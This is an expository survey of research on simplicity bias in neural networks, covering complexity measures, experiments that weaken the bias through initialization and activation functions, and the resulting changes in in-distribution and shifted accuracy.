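# Accuracy losses when neural network training is pushed away from simple solutions

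## What simplicity bias is and how it can be weakened

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network and its training to settle on simple functions among all those that fit the training data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, and they usually still do well on new examples. Classical learning theory predicts instead that such networks will fit the noise in their training examples and do badly on new ones. A popular explanation for their success is that they fit their data in a simple way, and that the patterns people want them to learn are mostly simple too. Researchers have tested this explanation by weakening the bias and measuring the effect on accuracy.

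### Why a learner needs an inductive bias

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem small enough that the possible functions can be counted. Each input is seven yes/no values, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and the network sees the correct yes/no answer for 64 of them. Because either answer remains possible for each of the other 64, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) match the training data perfectly, but only one of them is right on every unseen input. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better on the unseen inputs than a coin toss. The number of functions is far larger in realistic problems. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, 10 to the power 10,000 functions fit the training set but differ on the test set.

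An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data. For example, a linear model can only fit straight lines, which lets it learn from very few examples when the true function is a straight line. The "no free lunch" theorems show that every learner does equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions, so no inductive bias is best everywhere. A preference for simple functions therefore helps only when the target is simple.

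The preference also has to be strong, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so nearly all the functions that fit a training set are complicated. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, looked for this preference in untrained networks. They drew random weights for a small network with seven yes/no inputs up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. These frequencies estimate the network's prior over functions, which is the probability that random weights produce a given function. They estimated that these probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and all the functions that appeared frequently had low complexity. When they trained the network on complex, random-looking targets, it generalized poorly.

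So part of the bias is present before training starts. Researchers dispute how large a part, because much earlier work credited gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that the architecture can account for the bias without gradient descent. They trace the bias to particular popular components and argue that networks built from other parts lack it. They do not rule out that training also contributes. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) takes the view that common architectures, their initialization and training together skew the outcome sharply towards simple functions.

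### Three ways to measure complexity

In theory, the ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experimenters use measures they can compute instead.

Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how poorly a string can be compressed. For a function with yes/no inputs, the string is its list of outputs, one for each input in numerical order. The algorithm reads the string from the left and cuts off a new "word" whenever the stretch it is reading stops being a copy of something earlier. With N(x) for the number of words in a string x of length n, Valle Pérez and colleagues use

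K(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2,

and give the all-zeros and all-ones strings the value log₂(n). Take functions of three yes/no inputs, which have eight outputs, so that log₂(n) = 3. The constant function 00000000 scores 3. The function that repeats its last input is 01010101. It splits into 0, 1 and 010101, three words in either direction, and scores 9. The function that reports whether an odd number of inputs are "yes" is 01101001. It splits into 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1, again five words in either direction, and scores 15. That last function has a perfectly short description in English, which the compression algorithm misses. The score can also depend on the order in which one lists the inputs.

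Frequency content suits functions with continuous inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites a function as a sum of waves, with a coefficient f̃(k) for the wave that completes k cycles across the interval. Teney and colleagues define complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the size of the coefficients:

C(f) = Σ k·|f̃(k)| / Σ |f̃(k)|, summed over k = 1, 2, …, K.

A function made of a one-cycle wave with coefficient 3 and an eight-cycle wave with coefficient 1 scores (3×1 + 1×8) / 4 = 2.75.

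Total variation is how much a network's output rises and falls in total along a straight line between two inputs. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, average it over many pairs of training examples x₁ and x₂:

TV(f) = average of ∫ |f′(x)| dx from x₁ to x₂ ≈ |f(x_b) − f(x_a)| + |f(x_c) − f(x_b)| + …,

where f′ is the slope and x_a, x_b, x_c and so on are closely spaced points along the line. Outputs of 0, 0.5 and 1 give a total variation of 1. Outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give 3.

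A straight line and a fast sine wave show how the last two measures behave. All three functions below range between 0 and 1. The Fourier scores use 21 evenly spaced points and frequencies up to 10, and the total variations are exact.

| Function | Fourier complexity | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 0 to 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Sine wave, one cycle | 1 | 2 |
| Sine wave, eight cycles | 8 | 16 |

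Both measures score the fast sine far above the line, but they rank the line and the slow sine in opposite orders. The Fourier transform treats the interval as if it repeated forever, so the line appears to drop abruptly from 1 back to 0 at the edge, and representing a sudden drop requires high frequencies. On a grid five times finer, the line's Fourier score would exceed even the fast sine's. Teney and colleagues adopted total variation partly because Fourier measures need such careful handling. But total variation, unlike the Fourier score, doubles when a network's outputs are doubled.

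The measures mostly agree on actual networks. Teney and colleagues found close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility across randomly drawn networks, though they also saw differences between networks that no single number captured. Other studies use different measures. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) bases complexity on a function's highest-order derivatives. Some experiments use the norm of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses effective degree, a score from polynomials fitted to the network's output between data points. Whether one network is "simpler" than another therefore depends on the measure.

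### Familiar and shifted data

In-distribution accuracy is measured on new examples from the same source as the training data. Shifted accuracy, also called out-of-distribution accuracy, is measured on data from a different source. The two can diverge when the training data contain a spurious feature, which is a cue that predicts the label during training but not after the data shift.

A common test case is Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird 95 percent of the time. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports the worst-group accuracy of image networks trained on such data, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. It was 91.9 percent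 when birds and backgrounds were unrelated in training, 73.8 percent when they matched 95 percent of the time, and 38.4 percent when they always matched. The same networks scored about 94 percent when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, which shows that they had learned to recognize the birds but that the original backgrounds overrode this in their predictions.

### How experimenters weaken the bias

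A complexity-raising intervention is a change to a network or its training that makes the network more likely to learn complex functions. Mingard and colleagues intervene before training by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. Other interventions change the architecture, such as its depth, normalization layers or activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. Teney and colleagues learn a new activation function for each dataset. A regularizer, a term added to the training loss to favour some solutions over others, can reward complexity or penalize it. Another intervention sharpens the activation functions of a model that is already trained. Other methods steer networks away from the first solution they find, without targeting complexity. Some train several models together and reward them for disagreeing, while others prevent a new network from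 reusing what an earlier one learned. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts, on the reasoning that a problem engineers have struggled with for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so anything the weak network solves is probably a shortcut. Nearly all these changes alter more than complexity, so it is hard to tell what caused any change in accuracy.

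### The MNIST-CIFAR collages

Many of the later interventions are responses to a finding in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The study used images that stack an easy cue, a handwritten digit from MNIST, on a harder one, a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in the first class always combine a 0 with an automobile, and those in the second combine a 1 with a truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Either half of the image is enough to tell the classes apart. A standard image network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 percent accuracy.

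Shah and colleagues trained four well-known image networks on the collages, and all four classified them perfectly. To find out which half the networks used, they shuffled one half at a time among the test images, which breaks its link with the label. With the photographs shuffled, the networks still ranked the two classes perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where chance is 0.5, and their confidence hardly changed. The score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were shuffled instead. They found the same pattern with other digits and other kinds of vehicle.

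Ignoring the photograph may be harmless as long as the digit is reliable, so Shah and colleagues also made an artificial dataset in which the easy cue was unreliable. One coordinate separated the classes with a single cut but was right only 95 percent of the time. Every other coordinate was always right but took six cuts to use, because the two classes alternated along it in seven bands. Networks trained on the banded coordinates alone reached 100 percent accuracy. When the easy coordinate was included, networks relied on it exclusively and reached only 94 to 95 percent on test data, even after a search over training settings. Their training accuracy was above 98 percent, so they presumably memorized many of the examples that the easy cue got wrong. Simplicity bias thus reduced accuracy on familiar data, where it is supposed to help. However, the dataset was designed to produce this loss,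 and the experiment does not show how often real datasets contain both an easy, unreliable cue and a harder, more reliable one.

Kirichenko and colleagues later tested the collages and confirmed that a network scores 0 percent on the worst group when the digit always agrees with the label. But when the digit disagreed with the label in 1 or 5 percent of training images, the network did learn the photographs, and a simple classifier trained on its internal features could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests that the photographs have so little influence because training makes the digit features grow much faster, so a classifier needs weights about 50 times larger to use the other features.

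The training algorithm also matters. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used collages in which the digit predicted the label correctly 95 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was 0.81 percent with plain stochastic gradient descent and 14.17 percent with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The 0.81 percent result is hard to reconcile with what Kirichenko and colleagues found at the same correlation, probably because the training setups differed. Adam does not always help. When Shah and colleagues tried it on their artificial data, the networks still relied entirely on the easy coordinate.

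Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made the most direct attempt to force a network to use the photographs. Yunis trained a small network on the original collages, extracted the three strongest input directions from each of its weight matrices, and trained a new network that could not use them. Each round blocked three more directions. In early rounds, swapping the digits between classes raised the error rate to nearly 100 percent, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error rate above 70 percent, so the network had come to depend on them. Training error stayed near zero in every round, but error on new collages from the same source rose. The network was basic and poorly suited to photographs, which probably made the accuracy loss larger than necessary. The method failed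 when Yunis tried it on larger image networks.

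## Larger initial weights: Boolean functions, MNIST and CIFAR-10

One of the simplest ways to raise the complexity of the solutions a network finds is to make its initial weights vary more widely. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied networks with the ReLU activation function, for which the simplicity bias stays much the same whatever distribution the weights come from. They therefore could not tell whether the bias or some other property of the networks was responsible for their accuracy. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh, an older activation function that let them weaken the bias gradually. They released the work in 2023 as a preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, and *Nature Communications* published it in 2025 with the title reworded as a statement.

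### From order to chaos

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. Mingard and colleagues draw each initial weight from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the weight spread, σ_w, divided by the square root of the layer's width.

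Suppose two similar inputs produce sums of 0.2 and −0.2 at a tanh unit. The unit's outputs are 0.20 and −0.20, still close together. If the weights are eight times larger, the sums are 1.6 and −1.6 and the outputs are 0.92 and −0.92, almost as far apart as tanh allows. The next layer starts from this larger difference, and after enough layers, two inputs that differ in a single bit can produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, where the weights are small, the outputs for all inputs converge as depth grows. For an infinitely deep tanh network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum), the border between the two regimes is at a weight spread of 1.

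A function whose output changes erratically between neighbouring inputs has few patterns that would allow a short description, so chaos weakens the simplicity bias. In the study's *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the depth, width and weight spread are all infinite. Each output is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so every function on m inputs has the same probability, 2⁻ᵐ, and no simplicity bias remains.

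ReLU behaves differently because it never flattens out at the top. In the example above, it gives 0.2 and 0 with the original weights and 1.6 and 0 with the larger ones. Scaling every output by the same factor doesn't change a yes/no answer, which depends only on whether the final output is above zero. Bias terms make this inexact in deep networks, but Mingard and colleagues found that the ReLU prior over functions barely changed with the weight spread, so ReLU networks serve as a control.

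Real networks have finite depth, so the transition is gradual. In a reply to a referee in the journal's *Peer Review File*, Mingard and colleagues report that the balance between simple and complex functions in ten-layer networks doesn't start to shift appreciably until the weight spread reaches about 1.5.

### Results on Boolean functions

The main experiment uses the seven-input yes/no problem described earlier. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions from these inputs to a yes/no answer, called Boolean functions. The networks had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of them. Mingard and colleagues first estimated the prior from 100 million random draws of the weights at weight spreads from 1 to 8. They then trained networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained from 1,000 random initializations on 64 of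 the 128 input combinations until the network made no training errors, then tested on the other 64. They measured complexity with the Lempel-Ziv score, which runs from 7 for a constant function to 179 for the most complex function they saw in a large random sample.

On simple targets, networks with an initial weight spread of 1 made far fewer test errors than those with a spread of 8. The gap shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on the most complex ones. An unbiased learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit the training data, performed at chance on all targets.

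For targets with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5, networks whose initial weights had a spread of 1 most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with a spread of 8 typically learned a more complex one. Both had fitted the same amount of training data perfectly, so the difference was in their predictions for the unseen half of the data.

The advantage fades on complex targets, as the no-free-lunch theorems would lead us to expect. A learner that does well on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. The loss is usually too small to notice, because it is spread over a vast number of complex functions. Mingard and colleagues did observe it in a smaller test, where they trained networks on 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five inputs to compute parity, which is whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd or even. Networks with a spread of 1 did worse than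 chance.

The five-input test also produced a simple function that was hard for the networks to learn. It answers "yes" exactly when the last two inputs agree, so its outputs are 1001 repeated eight times, which compresses well. Yet it never appeared in 100 million random draws of the weights, and networks with a spread of 1 did not learn it very well. They did learn the seven-input version, and seven-input parity, when given 100 of the 128 input combinations. In this case accuracy followed the network's own prior more closely than Lempel-Ziv complexity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so has some kind of simplicity bias. The claim that networks favour simple functions is therefore informative only if the measure of simplicity is chosen independently of the network.

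Lowering the weight spread below 1 had little effect on the prior or on accuracy, even in the limit where tanh is effectively linear. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the simplicity bias but could not strengthen it much, so they could not test whether a stronger bias would have helped.

One referee in the *Peer Review File* called the seven-input setting "extremely unrealistic" and doubted that it could explain practical networks. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned a great deal about magnetism from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. They added a test with 128 yes/no inputs and up to 16,384 training examples. Networks with spreads of 1 and 2 learned a function that repeats the first input, and networks with larger spreads began to learn it when they had enough data. More complex targets were impossible to learn from that amount of data. These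 results are consistent with the seven-input ones, although the targets are still artificial.

### Why a somewhat weaker bias does so much damage

A network with a weight spread of 8 still has a very strong simplicity bias by most standards. Mingard and colleagues estimate that each of the simplest functions is about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Training still leads these networks to complex functions, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

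The number of functions of complexity K is roughly 2ᴷ because there are 2ᴷ strings of K binary digits, and each can be the shortest description of at most one function. The probability that random weights produce any function of complexity K is the number of such functions times the probability of each one:

P(K) ≈ 2ᴷ × P(f).

If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, it cancels the 2ᴷ growth in the number of functions, so P(K) is flat and the network is equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. If the bias is weaker, with P(f) proportional to 2^(−αK) and α less than 1, P(K) grows as 2^((1−α)K).

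If α = 1/2, a single function of complexity 10 has a probability proportional to 2⁻⁵ and a single function of complexity 100 has a probability proportional to 2⁻⁵⁰, so the simpler function is 2⁴⁵ times as probable. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 2⁹⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100. The network is therefore 2⁹⁰ / 2⁴⁵ = 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) times as likely to produce a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 10.

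| Probability of a single function | Total probability at complexity K | Total at K = 100 divided by total at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 2⁻ᴷ | Flat | 1 |
| Proportional to 2^(−0.9K) | Grows as 2^(0.1K) | 2⁹ = 512 |
| Proportional to 2^(−K/2) | Grows as 2^(K/2) | 2⁴⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Equal for all functions | Grows as 2ᴷ | 2⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The measured priors fit this account. The distribution over complexity was nearly flat with a weight spread of 1 and rose steeply towards complex functions with a spread of 8. The Lempel-Ziv score stretches the upper end of the complexity scale, but Mingard and colleagues found the same contrast with two other measures, one based on the balance of "yes" and "no" outputs and the other on the length of a logical formula for the function.

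Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, restates the condition in terms of rank. Sorting functions from most to least probable under a 2⁻ᴷ prior puts a function of complexity K at roughly position 2ᴷ, so its probability is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law). Mingard argues that efficient learning requires a prior of this form, because a flatter prior has too little simplicity bias and makes some test error unavoidable, while a steeper one has too much and makes the learner underfit many targets.

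### Predicting what training finds

The prior describes networks before training. Mingard and colleagues connect it to trained networks with Bayes' rule:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S).

Here S is the training set and P(f | S) is the probability of ending up with function f after training on S. The likelihood P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit S, so it is the same for every f. The training data therefore eliminate the functions that don't fit and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged from the prior.

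A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m independently drawn training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. For a function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, the chance of fitting 64 examples is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 percent. The chance is smaller in the experiment because no training input appears twice.

There are too many functions to apply the formula to each one, so Mingard and colleagues group them by complexity:

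P(K | S) is proportional to P(K) × (1 − ε(K))ᵐ.

They average the last factor over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity. This average peaks near the target's complexity, because functions that nearly match the target tend to be about as complex, and the peak sharpens as the training set grows. Multiplying the average by a flat prior leaves the peak roughly where it was, but multiplying it by the steeply rising prior of the networks with a spread of 8 moves the prediction towards more complex functions.

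Mingard and colleagues compared these predictions with the functions that trained networks learned from 32, 64 and 100 training examples. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence between prediction and result was 0.27 for one weight spread and 0.28 for the other, while the average divergence between the two sets of trained networks was 2.26. The predictions were not exact, since statistical tests showed different averages in all but two of the comparisons. However, they captured most of the difference between the networks without using any information about gradient descent.

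The agreement depends on how the networks are trained. Mingard points out that strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, can pull a network that starts in the chaotic regime back towards the ordered one, in which case its initial prior would be a poor guide to the function it learns. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows theoretically that choosing the smallest weights that fit the data is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

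### A learner with a complexity limit

Mingard and colleagues also restricted complexity directly. They gave a learner 100 of the 128 input combinations. The other 28 were unseen, so 2²⁸ functions (about 270 million) fit the data, few enough for a computer to check them all. The learner discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and picked at random from the rest.

When the limit was below the complexity of the target, the learner usually could not fit the training data. Its test error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and then rose roughly in a straight line as the limit increased. A standard result in learning theory explains the straight line. If a learner chooses from a list of N functions and finds one that fits m examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error is at most

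(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a complexity limit of K, N is about 2ᴷ, so ln N grows in proportion to K. For 100 examples and 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 25 percent when K is 30 and 46 percent when K is 60.

The bound depends only on the number of functions in the list. Mingard and colleagues note that an equally short list of complicated functions would give the same guarantee if one of them fit the data. Limiting complexity is one natural way to shorten the list when the target is likely to be simple.

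They applied the same limits to neural networks. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further hardly affected networks with a weight spread of 1, because they rarely produced complex functions. The solutions found in 10,000 samples all had a complexity below about 70 for a spread of 1 and above about 70 for a spread of 8.

### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mingard and colleagues then trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had 2, 5 or 10 layers of 200 units and were trained until they classified every training image correctly. On both datasets, test error rose with the spread of the initial weights and with depth, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime.

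Mingard plots the MNIST errors on a scale marked from 10 to 70 percent and the CIFAR-10 errors on one from 56 to 68 percent. The effect was apparently large on MNIST and much smaller on CIFAR-10, where even the best of these networks misclassified more than half of the test images. Fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs, and these were trained on 5,000 images, a tenth of the usual training set. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence about networks used in practice.

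Lempel-Ziv complexity is impractical for images, so Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of sampled images for which a small change to the pixel values can change the network's answer. A high ratio means that boundaries between classes run close to many images. Random ten-layer networks with a weight spread of 2 were much more likely to have a high ratio on MNIST images than those with a spread of 1.

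They also trained 1,000 ten-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images, making the target more complex by randomizing 0, 25 or 50 percent of the labels. Networks with a spread of 1 were much more accurate than those with a spread of 2 when the labels were clean, and the advantage shrank as more labels were randomized. This matches the Boolean results, but it is weak evidence that simplicity was the cause. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so they would probably shrink the advantage of any better learner, whatever made it better. A stronger test would use a complex but learnable target on which the less biased network is more accurate.

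### Independent evidence, and effects that bypass the prior

In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020), Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur found an even larger effect with a different activation function, a sine wave. They trained two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), enlarging only the initial weights of the first layer. As they made these weights larger, test accuracy fell to chance while training accuracy remained perfect.

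Their explanation resembles the account of chaos in tanh networks. They prove that the average similarity between a sine network's internal representations of two inputs is at most

h × exp(−σ²d²/2),

where h is the number of hidden units, σ is the standard deviation of the first-layer weights and d is the distance between the inputs. For inputs at a distance of 1, the limit falls from 0.61h at σ = 1 to about 0.000004h at σ = 5. Once the representations of two images have nothing in common, a training step that corrects the network's answer for one has almost no effect on the other. The network memorizes each image separately and learns nothing about new ones. Smaller was not always better, however: below a certain weight size, the benefit of shrinking the weights further disappeared.

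Mehta and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the learned functions, and some of their results are hard to explain by complexity. Test accuracy also fell in ReLU networks, though less severely, and rescaling the weights of such a network hardly changes which functions it tends to represent. They traced the drop to the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. When the initial outputs are very large, the usual loss produces no correction for correct guesses and a full-sized correction for wrong ones, as if the network were certain of every guess. Images of the same class then push the weights in different directions, whereas with small outputs they push in nearly the same direction. Accuracy also dropped in networks with linear activations, which can only compute linear functions however large their initial weights, so a shift towards more complex functions is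 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The ReLU controls of Mingard and colleagues support the same conclusion. On the Boolean task, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, did well at every weight spread, as expected given their unchanged prior. With squared error, which penalizes any output that isn't exactly the target of 1 or −1, larger weight spreads made ReLU networks less accurate too. The prior had not changed, so it cannot explain this drop in accuracy, which Mingard and colleagues attribute to solutions that separate the two classes by only a narrow margin. The cross-entropy result also differs from what Mehta and colleagues saw in ReLU networks on images, perhaps because Mehta and colleagues increased the weights by factors of ten and in only one layer.

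Large initial weights can also affect accuracy by changing how a network learns. The training steps become small relative to the weights, so the weights barely change. Chizat and Bach called this lazy training in 2018. The network then has to fit the data with its initial random features. Mehta and colleagues tried many learning rates for the first layer, including much higher ones, but the sine networks either still memorized the training data or stopped fitting it.

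Lazy training is probably not the main cause of the Boolean results. Mingard and colleagues trained only the last layer of a very wide network, which prevents it from learning new features, and obtained a distribution of functions close to that of ordinary training. The image networks have far too many possible functions for them to calculate the corresponding likelihoods, so lazy training may have contributed to the losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

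## Activation functions and layers that set a network's preferred complexity

Larger initial weights made tanh networks favour more complex functions but barely affected ReLU networks, so the strength of the simplicity bias depends on how a network is built. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues measured how the bias varies across seven activation functions and several kinds of layer. They concluded that each architecture has its own preferred level of complexity and that neural networks have no inherent preference for simplicity. The most popular components set the preferred level low.

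### Measuring complexity before training

Teney and colleagues take a network with two inputs and one output, draw its weights at random, and compute its output at 64 × 64 evenly spaced points in a square. The 4,096 outputs form a greyscale image of the function. Each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s and s, where

s = α × √(6 / (number of inputs to the layer + number of outputs)).

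Setting α to 1 gives a standard range for initial weights. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, s is about 0.11 when α is 1 and 1.1 when α is 10.

They score each image in three ways. The first is a two-dimensional version of the Fourier score described earlier. The second uses polynomials instead of waves and averages their orders instead of frequencies. The third rounds the outputs to ten levels and counts the entries in the dictionary that Lempel-Ziv compression builds. Smooth shading scores low on all three, and an image like television static scores high. Because the procedure involves no training, any difference between two networks must come from their architecture or the range of their weights.

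### What each component does

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections | Push it close to the minimum at any depth |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
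| Gating | Raises it, especially with depth and large weights |
| Width and size of bias terms | No effect |

With some activation functions, larger weights make a unit's output vary more sharply. If a sine unit computes sin(wx) and x runs from −1 to 1, its output completes about one cycle when w is 3 and about ten when w is 30. A Gaussian unit produces a bump that narrows as w grows, and a tanh unit produces a step that steepens. A ReLU unit has a single bend however large w is. Stacking layers of sine, Gaussian or tanh units multiplies the variation and can take a tanh network into the chaotic regime described earlier. A ReLU network can still represent very complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws almost never produce.

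Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation functions and depth adds little complexity. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the values inside a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which cancels any overall change in the size of the weights. The network then usually multiplies the normalized values by a learned number. With an activation such as GELU, whose behavior depends slightly on the size of its input, changing that number adjusts the complexity. Gating multiplies a layer's output by other values computed from the same input. The product varies faster than its factors, just as a wave multiplied by itself has twice the frequency.

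Some of the steepest rises occur at weight sizes that nobody would normally use for initialization. Teney and colleagues tested values up to α = 50 for tanh and α = 20 for sine. They argue that these sizes still matter because large values inside a network have the same effect as large weights and arise during training.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It adds up waves of every frequency, and training adjusts each wave's height and phase. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. They trained it to predict a pixel's brightness from its position, using 40 percent of the pixels in a small photograph. It reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the other pixels looked essentially random, the same failure the unbiased learner showed on Boolean functions.

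### Matching the network to the target

Teney and colleagues used modular addition to test whether a weaker simplicity bias can help, because they needed a learnable target that was too complex for ReLU networks. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the answer is "yes" if their sum divided by M leaves a remainder of at most half of M. A sum of 23 leaves a remainder of 3 whether M is 10 or 4, but the answer is "yes" for M = 10 and "no" for M = 4. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often as the sum rises, so the versions with M = 10, 7 and 4 have low, medium and high frequency.

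The networks had four layers with 128 units per layer, and each was trained with five random seeds. The input of every activation function was multiplied by a constant, the prefactor. A larger prefactor raises the preferred complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks much as larger weights would. Because it doesn't enlarge the weights, it avoids the lazy training that large initial weights can cause, but it still makes the output more sensitive to each training step.

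ReLU networks solved only the low-frequency version. They could reach perfect training accuracy on the other two but failed on new examples. Some networks with other activations solved all three with a well-chosen prefactor. For Gaussian networks, the best prefactor grew with the target's frequency, so a setting that helped on the high-frequency task was too large for the low-frequency one. Here a weaker simplicity bias raised in-distribution accuracy on complex targets and lowered it on simple ones, an effect that the random-label experiments on MNIST could not test.

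In a second experiment, Teney and colleagues tested accuracy under distribution shift. They attached a strip of uniform grey to each MNIST digit and trained networks with two layers of 64 units to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The shade of the strip gave the same answer in 97 percent of the training images and was random in the rest. They measured reliance on the digit with a test set in which the shade was random, and reliance on the shade with one in which the digit was random.

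With small prefactors, tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the shade, the simpler cue. Their accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate prefactor and fell at larger ones, most sharply with sine, whose complexity also rises fastest. The study defines accuracy as 1 minus the average error and treats 0.5 as chance. But a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72, so moderate scores are weak evidence that a network learned the digits.

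### Preferred complexity as a prediction

A universal preference for simplicity cannot explain these peaks. If simpler were always better, accuracy would fall steadily as the prefactor rose. Teney and colleagues state their alternative formally. If random networks of some architecture have complexity c, trained ones have complexity g(c), where g is an unknown function that preserves the ordering of architectures. For a target F and two architectures with preferred complexities c₁ and c₂, the first generalizes better if

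|C(F) − g(c₁)| < |C(F) − g(c₂)|.

An architecture should do better when the complexity of the functions it tends to learn is closer to that of the target. For example, if one architecture tends to learn functions with a complexity of 0.2 and another functions with a complexity of 0.6, the second should do better on a target of 0.5 and the first on a target of 0.3. This would explain the success of ReLU networks, whose low preferred complexity matches the kinds of target that people usually want to learn. Teney and colleagues found support for this in a 2025 study of learned activation functions, where ReLU was close to optimal for image classification but not for several other kinds of task.

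This idea is more precise because it predicts failures in both directions, but its formal version is too strong. Some activation functions failed on modular addition even with a tuned prefactor, and Teney and colleagues conclude that matching complexity helps but is not sufficient. Because g is unknown, the theory also cannot predict the best prefactor for a new task.

Some architectures also probably have no single preferred level of complexity, and a range of levels may describe them better in some settings. Teney and colleagues found almost no variation in complexity among random ReLU networks. But Mingard and colleagues found that random tanh networks with the strongest bias were spread almost evenly across levels of complexity, and they credited the networks' accuracy to this spread. The two studies measured different things, however. The first scored continuous outputs over two inputs,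 and the second scored yes/no outputs over seven.

### Whether the preference survives training

All of this assumes that random networks indicate how trained ones behave. In the photograph task, networks whose random functions contained more high frequencies also learned functions with more of them. Teney and colleagues then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks reverted to low complexity, so the complexity they had learned depended on the exact value of each weight. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks kept some of the added complexity, so they had evidently gained it partly by enlarging their weights.

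Ramasinghe and colleagues had earlier concluded that a network's complexity at the start of training causes its complexity at the end. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture causes both. In preliminary experiments, they trained ReLU and tanh networks on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones. The tanh networks kept the fast components longer, but with enough further training the effect of the first task disappeared in both kinds of network.

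The preference does not seem to require gradient descent either. Chiang and colleagues had shown that randomly sampled weights generalize well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues report that this finding holds with a different loss function but not with the network that has no frequency preference.

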